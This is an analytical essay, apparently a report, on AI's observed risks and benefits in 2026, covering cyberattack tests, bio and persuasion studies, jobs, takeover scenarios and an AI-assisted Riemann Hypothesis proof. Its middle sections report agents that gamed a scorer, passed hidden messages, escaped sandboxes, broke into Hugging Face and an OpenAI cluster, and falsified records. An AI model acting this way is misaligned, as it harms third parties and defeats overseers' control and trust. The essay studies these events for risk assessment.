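AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could be chance. But models from two companies had now completed an attack that no model could complete a few months before.

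By Voss's arithmetic for long tasks, raising a model's success rate on single steps from 96.3 to 98.4 percent doubles its completion rate on a 32-step task, from 30 to 60 percent. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one success about 97 percent of the time.

Nine failed attempts would probably alert somebody in a real company, however. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also began with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

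In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group reportedly broke into a few of the organisations, even though Claude invented some of its findings, including passwords that did not work.

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous abilities. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person supplies only the goal. AISI could not establish this ability in its spring tests.

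The designation is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and a reputation for dangerous power can be good advertising. But it also had a drawback for OpenAI, which limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Some outsiders had reached a similar view earlier. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in the summer that safety experts saw "critical" ability in an attack that OpenAI's agents had already carried out.

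### Agents that act without permission

AISI told its models to attack, but people also fear that a system will do harm that nobody asked for. To do so, it would have to notice an opportunity outside its task, get past the barriers and keep going.

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents (models that work through a task by themselves with tools) to work on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises. Each agent was meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed:

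- On 8 July an agent that could not solve its exercise found a way to leave messages where other agents would read them. The agents also regained access to the internet.
- On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which users had left exposed online.
- On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Over the next day they gained wide control of its systems and copied some private data.
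- From 13 July agents attacked OpenAI's own internal network, and they eventually gained full control of a research cluster.
- On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm. A day later staff connected the activity to the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls this a turning point and the first known cyberattack that AI systems conceived, designed and carried out.

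OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were mostly trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the exercises mentioned in the messages were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check how they had found each answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that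 scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents' chains of thought show that they knew the rules. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it served the goal. Another paused over the same question until a fellow agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined.

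An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI describes the model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but withheld some details of its training from the published investigation, so outsiders cannot rule out an unusual design. Sol, which the public could already use, accounted for the other 5 percent and reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face.

OpenAI attributes this behaviour to training. In a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the research model, elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more frequent as training went on. Some of the cheating earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur. OpenAI thinks the messages began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. Such training could produce both habits in a transformer, and might equally produce them in whatever architecture replaces it.

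Human mistakes also contributed. OpenAI ran the exercises with weaker safeguards than its public products have. One of its teams had noticed the messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of missed warning as a central finding of the company's technical report.

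The outside investigation also has limits. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI and relied on Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. They found errors in Sol's analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. They were not asked to assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Other cases make it harder to attribute what happened in July to one company's bad luck. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had since April broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

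Present systems have shown that they can act harmfully without instructions, but they have not caused great damage. The known break-ins came from tests, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or services. In November Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted another weekly rise in cyber incidents, but most of the affected organisations denied they had been attacked. They blamed AI traffic that overloaded their systems, or urgent security updates that crashed them.

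### Biological weapons

In biology, people fear that an AI system might guide an untrained person through laboratory work or help an expert make something new. There are more novices than experts, but novices have to learn to do manual work that no chatbot can do for them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading LLMs and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks chosen to resemble steps in the biological work that people fear. In the LLM group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

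These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from nine points worse with an LLM to six points better, so the result is compatible with an LLM nearly doubling the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. It did not test the much stronger models of 2026, and no comparable trial of them has appeared.

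The public has to rely largely on developers' judgements of those models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a skilled team can use advice that a novice cannot.

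No attack has occurred to settle the matter, and forecasters should not wait for one, because capable people who want to kill on a large scale are rare. Years could pass without an attack even if the models had made one much easier. It looks fairly likely that present systems can help experts, but it remains unproven that they can turn a novice into a threat.

### Persuasion

Manipulating people on a large scale requires changing minds cheaply and repeatedly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is a harder test than asking whether an opinion has shifted.

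An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, helps explain where the ability comes from. They tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Further training aimed at persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Both methods are inexpensive changes to existing models, and both tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

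Hallucination is a much smaller handicap for a propagandist than for a doctor, because a false statement that sounds specific can still win an argument, at least until somebody checks it.

But persuasive effects measured in experiments don't translate directly into election results, because participants in an experiment have agreed to listen. A campaign first has to get a voter to start a conversation and stay in it, while rival campaigns and family members try to persuade the same person. Zvi also thinks AI persuasion improved little in 2026, unlike most other abilities. He guesses that models learned the simple tactics early and that further progress requires a leap to more advanced ones. He adds that the companies are partly trying to avoid that leap, so the slow progress is poor evidence of a fundamental limit.

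### Jobs

AI can reduce employment without being able to do any worker's whole job. If it does enough routine work, an employer who would have hired five beginners hires four.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen look for this effect in American payroll records, in research that began with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). In their August 2026 update, they estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers. The update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", also finds that AI has not put large numbers of people out of work.

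It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused, because remote work may have contributed. Programmers and many other office workers whose tasks suit AI can work from home, but beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that junior software engineers at one large company received more feedback on their code when they sat close to their team. If remote work makes beginners harder to train, employers might hire fewer of them in these occupations even without AI. The two causes are hard to separate by timing, because remote work spread only about two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

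A better test looks at jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and still found a decline among young workers, which is evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation. However, there are fewer such jobs. Rising interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may also have affected software companies more than others. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

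### Loss of control

The gravest fear is that systems more capable than people will pursue their own goals and that people will be unable to stop them. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the main method for training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures on this in November 2026. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems run things as humans do now, and anyone who objected would have as much chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military.

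He sees a high risk of this within three years. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He also says that no such number is based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable cases. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, in a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people in that community mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

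The scenario has several parts, and the July incident provides evidence on some of them.

| Part of the scenario | Observed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Systems pursue an aim that their developers did not intend | Yes | Agents tried to fool a scorer, against their instructions |
| They escape confinement | Yes | Agents reached the internet and other companies' computers |
| Many of them cooperate | Yes | Some agents assigned work to others, though they also got in each other's way |
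| They conceal what they do | In part | Agents falsified some records, mainly to fool the scorer |
| They treat people as obstacles to overcome | Not in July | Christiano counts this among the main things the incident lacked |
| They try to take control permanently | Not in July | Christiano counts this too |
| They surpass people at nearly everything | No | Superhuman results in mathematics, frequent failures on longer research tasks |
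| They defeat organised human opposition | No | Conjecture |

The entry on concealment needs qualifying, because Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The most serious cases were like one in which an agent proposed a harmful software change under a misleading description. That is still deception, but it is far from a sustained effort to hide things from people.

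The main question is how much evidence the observed parts provide about the others. Christiano thinks training rewards high scores and that models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. On this view, agents that regard people as obstacles would be a further step in the same direction. The July agents did begin to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group later, even when these did not help with their own exercises. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

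The July agents' aim, however, stayed close to a test score. Their attack on Hugging Face faded on 12 July partly because it had produced nothing that helped with the scorer, and partly because many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. A takeover would require systems that keep themselves running and have goals that extend beyond the test. The incident shows that agents can acquire unwanted goals, but it provides little evidence of how ambitious those goals will become.

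#### Does the danger need an intelligence explosion?

Many takeover scenarios rely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the resulting better systems speed it up further, and abilities quickly rise far beyond human level. In November, METR and OpenAI published quite different estimates of how much AI already speeds up this research. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that people concerned about safety spend too much time on this question.

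Smith's first argument, about policy, is that slowing AI down would help mainly if progress is steady. If some level of ability triggers an explosion, slower progress only postpones it. Halving the pace might move the date from 2032 to 2037. He thinks that governments could slow AI down but not stop it, and that safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

Smith's argument underrates the extra years between 2032 and 2037. It succeeds only if work done before an explosion makes little difference to the outcome. But researchers could use those years to work out how to give systems acceptable goals before an explosion starts, and those goals might shape everything that follows. Christiano similarly wants developers to slow down now so that they have the security and institutions to slow down more sharply later.

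His second argument matters more for the deferral claim. Within three years, AI went from adding unreliably to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody calls this an explosion. He expects that AI improving at the same steady rate will become superhuman in most fields before long, which could be just as dangerous as an explosion. He also points out that steady improvement can have sudden effects, because a technology spreads quickly once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, as electric power did in factories. Similarly, no model took over AISI's simulated network until one was good enough to complete every step.

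If Smith is right, loss of control does not depend on runaway self-improvement. But he assumes steady progress will continue until machines surpass people in most fields. Someone who thinks today's systems are limited in kind rejects that assumption, so the disagreement is more about that limit than about runaway self-improvement.

### Are these only the failures of powerful tools?

Someone who thinks AI's dangers await a new architecture can best reply that none of these harms is the catastrophe people feared. Companies have always had to deal with hackers, faulty software, propaganda and changes in the job market. AI systems add to these problems because they are powerful but fallible tools, much as Sublime expected. Even Smith, who believes that superhuman AI has in some sense arrived, wrote in another Noahpinion essay that "the world remains much the same".

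The reply is strongest on jobs. Replacing most office workers would take systems that complete long assignments reliably, and OpenAI estimates that its agents still fail at most of the longer research tasks. A shortage of openings for young programmers is a real harm, but it doesn't show that current systems could cause mass unemployment.

The reply fails for cyberattacks. People feared that AI would make break-ins cheaper and easier to automate, and it has. An attacker can fail many times and still benefit from one success, so AI's fallibility offers limited protection. A disaster such as a long nationwide power failure would take more than known attacks have achieved. But the remaining obstacles are better defences and the attackers' intentions, and neither depends on a new architecture.

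The word "tool" also fits the July agents badly, since nobody told them to target Hugging Face. A defender of the reply can rightly say that the agents were confused, but their confusion helped cause the attack. If they had known that the scorer did not check their methods, they would have had little reason to break into another company. More accurate systems might have avoided this attack, so a system's mistakes are no reason to expect it to be harmless.

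The reply that present systems cannot give a novice enough help with biological weapons may be true, but the only randomised trial is too small and too old to show it. Mass persuasion is similarly unsettled, because experiments show that AI is good at persuading people in conversation, but nobody has measured what it could do to a whole electorate.

For the remaining harm, loss of control, the reply holds for now because no system has tried to take over or been strong enough to succeed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams distinguishes the direction AI is heading from its speed and scale. The July incident moved in the direction that Christiano and others had feared, but on a much smaller scale. A takeover would require systems much stronger across many fields, which today's designs may or may not be able to provide. Those systems would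 also have to aim for control, and the July agents acquired their unwanted aims through training, without any known change of architecture.

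## Which expected benefits have appeared, and what holds back the rest?

People expect AI to bring faster science, cures for diseases and much greater wealth, but so far these benefits have arrived very unevenly. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades, but in a large McKinsey survey that summer, most firms still reported no effect of AI on their profits.

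### The Riemann Hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, whose behaviour reflects how prime numbers are spread out. For s greater than 1 it is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Riemann guessed that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. This would limit how irregular the primes can be. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and if Riemann was right, a standard formula estimates that number to within about 1.1 million.

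On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no paper. Volunteers who unpacked the code counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used as steps), according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

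An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages:

1. Methods from number theory put a ceiling on certain weighted counts of primes. Over long ranges, such a count up to x exceeds its expected value by at most x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. Most of the difficulty lies here.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part β greater than 1/2, these counts would keep swinging above their expected values by about x^β and would eventually break the ceiling. So there is no such zero.
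3. Apart from the negative even numbers, zeros come in mirrored pairs on either side of 1/2. Since none lies to the right, none lies to the left.

#### What the checkers established

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" works like a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. Using it requires a proof of A, and a small program called the kernel checks that the two fit. If the kernel accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, so nobody has to read 17 million lines to verify it.

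There are still ways for such a proof to mislead. On 21 November the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the result. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had checked:

- The code might state the hypothesis wrongly. But the statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
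- The files might not compile. Dozens of people compiled them and got the same result.
- The code might prove a slightly different theorem. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
- The kernel might have a bug. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that come with a proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

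The last point had become more pressing during the year. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of those two checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent would rather exploit a bug than do the work. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked, but it was sensible to guard against it after the July agents tried to fool a scorer. The volunteers therefore ran the checkers on a copy of the proof that could not execute any code.

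The kernel also addresses LeCun's point about compounding errors. Suppose each of the 819,000 results had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a mistake. The chance that all of them were correct would be (1 − 0.00001)^819,000, or about 0.03 percent. A proof of this size in ordinary mathematical prose would therefore almost certainly contain errors. The kernel rejects each faulty step, so the model can repair it and continue.

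The result is slightly narrower than some headlines suggested. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but Maier points out that the code covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and that mathematicians often use that name for a much broader statement.

#### What people do not yet understand

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped check the proof, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Some of the early alarm about this came from a misunderstanding. Alpöge had written that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the figure. Three days later he apologised and said he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

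On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff released two much shorter versions of the code, one of about 300,000 lines meant for readers and one of about 76,000 lines. Both prove the same theorems. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code and documentation, that people mainly directed it, and that no mathematician had yet read the new version in full.

Explanations in ordinary mathematical language are also appearing. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the core of the argument in 15 steps, in a 265-page draft that still lacks some intermediate proofs. Two fuller reconstructions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems wrote much of both, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that nobody has independently reviewed either in full. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension to further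 functions, but its code assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to check that it states them correctly.

It is also unclear whether the proof contains new concepts. Many mathematicians had expected that only a new theory could settle the problem. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. One analysis of the original code found that the final argument needs only 6.6 percent of it. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that Mathlib had never included. The analysis doesn't show whether the 6.6 percent is original. Critics who think language models can only recombine known ideas could still be right, but recombination would then be much more powerful than most critics have allowed.

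#### Who did what

By his own account, Alpöge chose the direction. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 method for proving an easier counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. The method relies on a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so a long chain of mathematical transformations replaced it. Claude worked out that the chain needed about √x links for primes up to x, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

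Lean can confirm the theorem but not Alpöge's account of how it was proved. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and his note came a day after the company's shares began trading, although he rejects the cynical reading of the timing. It is safer to conclude that an expert and a model together did something no expert had managed alone than that the model could have done it by itself. Still, Claude's contribution seems to have been large, and an earlier result makes the account more believable. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

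The company has not disclosed how it built the version Alpöge used. If it is a transformer trained in the usual way, the proof refutes any claim that such systems cannot contribute to mathematics at the highest level. If it is something new, then a new kind of system that can do such work already exists. Either way, the proof counts against a forecast that puts such results decades away.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that the institute hasn't decided whether to pay for the AI proof, and that the prize rules date from before AI (The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). Those rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December,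 calls the announcement historic but says that "rigorous human understanding" is still to come, and defends an unhurried evaluation. The delay therefore reflects the institute's purpose in creating the prizes, which was to deepen human understanding, rather than doubt about the proof. A verified proof that nobody can explain provides only part of that benefit.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One of them proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had not expected to see it proved in his lifetime. He thinks the proof combines many ideas that people had already toyed with, while Alpöge's seems at first glance to use "completely different ingredients".

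Many of the 722 manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. TNW reports that a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another of Clay's prize problems, had not gone through OpenAI's standard procedure. The number of correct new theorems may therefore be lower than 722.

OpenAI used the same model for a proof that it claimed in September had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, researchers have less confidence in that proof than in Alpöge's, and some allege that OpenAI relied more on other people's earlier work than it acknowledged.

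### Fields where checking is expensive

Few other valuable things are as easy to test as a formal proof, which a computer can check for very little money. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes on the day Alpöge published it.

Suppose one in a thousand of a system's ideas is right. If each test takes a minute, a computer can get through a thousand ideas in 17 hours. If each test takes a month, a laboratory running one at a time needs 83 years. To expect a success within a year, the laboratory would need a system whose ideas are right about one time in twelve. The same system could therefore transform a field where tests are quick and be nearly useless in one where they are slow. Slow tests also limit training, because reinforcement learning depends on grading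 huge numbers of attempts.

The Riemann proof still required more than blind trial and error. A kernel accepts any valid lemma, however pointless, so someone has to judge which of countless provable statements lead towards the goal. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude often made that judgement. The same ability might carry over to biology or economics. Bridson thinks it will, and compares mathematics to the canary in a coal mine. But nobody can infer from mathematics alone how much will carry over.

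An example from biology shows how hard it can be to tell what an AI contributed. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, a set of proteins that carry out chemical reactions. The New York Times then asked, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen told the newspaper that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The disagreement is about what Claude added, which matters more here than whether the enzymes work. Outsiders have to reconstruct who knew what and when, and no program can do that for them, whereas everybody knew beforehand that no proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed. Mathematicians have similar quarrels over credit, as the Navier–Stokes case shows, but they can settle separately whether a result is true.

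Biology has also had one of AI's clearest successes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 blind contest, which used proteins whose measured shapes had not yet been published, many of its predictions came close to the accuracy of the laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since released predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

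AlphaFold only predicts protein structures. It isn't a language model, though its network relies heavily on attention, as transformers do. So a large scientific benefit arrived without continual learning, a general world model or anything else that critics say current AI lacks. However, it depended on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. AlphaFold learned from these, and its predictions could be checked against measured structures. No comparable collection exists for most questions in biology, such as how a molecule will affect a sick person over ten years.

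### From faster work to more output

Software is the natural place to look for economic benefits, because models are good at writing it and computers can test much of it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. By February 2026, METR's follow-up suggested that developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. Many now avoided tasks that they would have to do without AI, which probably made the estimate of time saved too low. The tools had improved, but the first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

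Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan summarises their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A bottleneck can produce a gap of that size. Suppose writing code is a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that share 2.8 times as fast while the rest stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

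1 / (1 − f + f/2.8)

which equals 1.3 if f is about 36 percent. The remaining 64 percent would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. This is only an illustration, since some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed. But it shows how a tool can be excellent at its own part of a job and still change the total modestly. Faster coding also cannot create more users, which may be why downloads lagged.

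Company accounts show even less benefit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37 percent. That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so profits could have grown at firms that already reported one. Firms also tend to pay for retraining and reorganisation before they see the returns. Still, if agents were already replacing large amounts of paid work, more firms ought to have reported an effect on profit.

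Many firms have barely started using AI. In US Census Bureau figures reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), and the economist Alex Tabarrok, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, about six points a year, half would be using it in about 2031. It may happen sooner, because new technologies often spread faster midway than at the start. But a firm can count as a user without changing much about how it works.

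### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected something like this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of better methods, the development of products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that adoption sets the pace of economic change and will take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took roughly 40 years and required new skills and new ways of managing people. Noah Smith uses electric power to show that a technology can spread suddenly once it pays for itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account explains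 why reaching that point can take so long.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but when outsiders examined it in hospital use, it missed two thirds of the cases. Hospitals with that experience will want evidence from real patients before they trust the next system, and collecting that evidence takes time, however intelligent the system is.

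Believers in rapid change reply that, unlike the electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, a capable enough AI system could help with its own introduction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a "drop-in remote worker" would need much less tedious integration work than present tools, because it could read the manuals, join the meetings and use the same software as a new employee. Companies might then go from little use to heavy use very quickly. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reached a related conclusion from the Riemann proof. In Raj (2026), *Superintelligence is arriving*, he says that the remaining gaps are now in specialist know-how, experimentation and "plumbing" (the connections between models and the systems they have to work with), rather than in intelligence. Wang's company has invested heavily in AI,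 so his optimism needs support from elsewhere.

The work that followed the Riemann proof offers a little evidence that a model can remove an obstacle much faster than people can. A model had produced the original code, and volunteers who tried to shrink it by deleting unused parts could remove only about 8 percent. Their reduced version never compiled. Anthropic's staff and Claude cut the original by more than 99 percent within five days of its release. A full build had taken 21 hours on a powerful rented machine and now takes one or two on an ordinary computer.

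Some obstacles to using AI agents in a company remain however capable the agents become. A manager has to grant access to confidential records, an insurer has to accept the liability, and employees have to describe their work to something that may replace them. The July break-ins have given careful firms a good reason to grant less access, and more capable agents may frighten them more.

So far the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor. Abilities rose greatly while the Census share rose by only four points. But the reply that agents can speed up their own adoption concerns systems that can work without supervision, and OpenAI estimated that in October its own agents still failed at most longer research tasks. The reply can't be tested until such agents exist.

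Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument gives little support to the deferral claim. A system with a completely new architecture would still need acceptance from the same managers, insurers and hospitals, so slow adoption is a reason to expect late benefits from any kind of system. Slow adoption protects less against misuse, because a criminal can use a new tool without a legal department's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use the same tools, but a hospital or a small town's water company is likely to adopt them later than attackers do.

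### Sorting the missing benefits

A missing benefit is evidence for the deferral claim only if it is missing because the system lacks something that a different kind of system would have. Four examples show how much the causes differ.

| Missing benefit | Main obstacle | Would a new architecture help? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that learns a job over many years | Absent ability: lasting learning after training | Quite possibly |
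| Long research projects without supervision | Unreliability | Only if error rates stop falling without one |
| Higher profits from tools that firms already have | Slow adoption | Very little |
| New medicines | Clinical trials and approval, and scarce data about the human body | In part |

If everyone had already adopted today's systems, with full access and no legal barriers, many firms would make more money, so incomplete adoption must be what holds that benefit back. The assistant would still fail to build up years of experience, unless the notes that worked for Claude on short robot tasks also work over years. Household robots would also still be held back partly by the limits of today's systems. These are the cases that give real support to the claim that AI's benefits wait for new architectures.

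Unreliability is harder to classify. A system that completes a third of its long tasks has the ability in some sense, but nobody can leave it to work unsupervised. OpenAI's estimates for its agents rose substantially between March and October, which suggests that ordinary improvement is still reducing the problem. If the estimates levelled off for several generations of models, the failures would start to look like a limit that ordinary improvement can't remove.

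Drug development shows how several causes can hold back a single benefit. Suppose it takes four years to find a promising molecule and seven to test it in people and get approval. A system that found the molecule in an afternoon would shorten the total from eleven years to seven, and a better system could not shorten it further. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions cut that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, though each would take just as long. Such predictions require knowledge of how whole bodies respond, which is scarce mainly because experiments on people are slow, expensive and rightly subject to strict rules. A new architecture might learn more from existing data, but it would still have to wait for the trials.

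## What do researchers and forecasters expect?

People who expect AI's large effects to come late often cite a March 2025 survey report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). This finding addresses only one of the three parts of the deferral claim.

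### The AAAI survey

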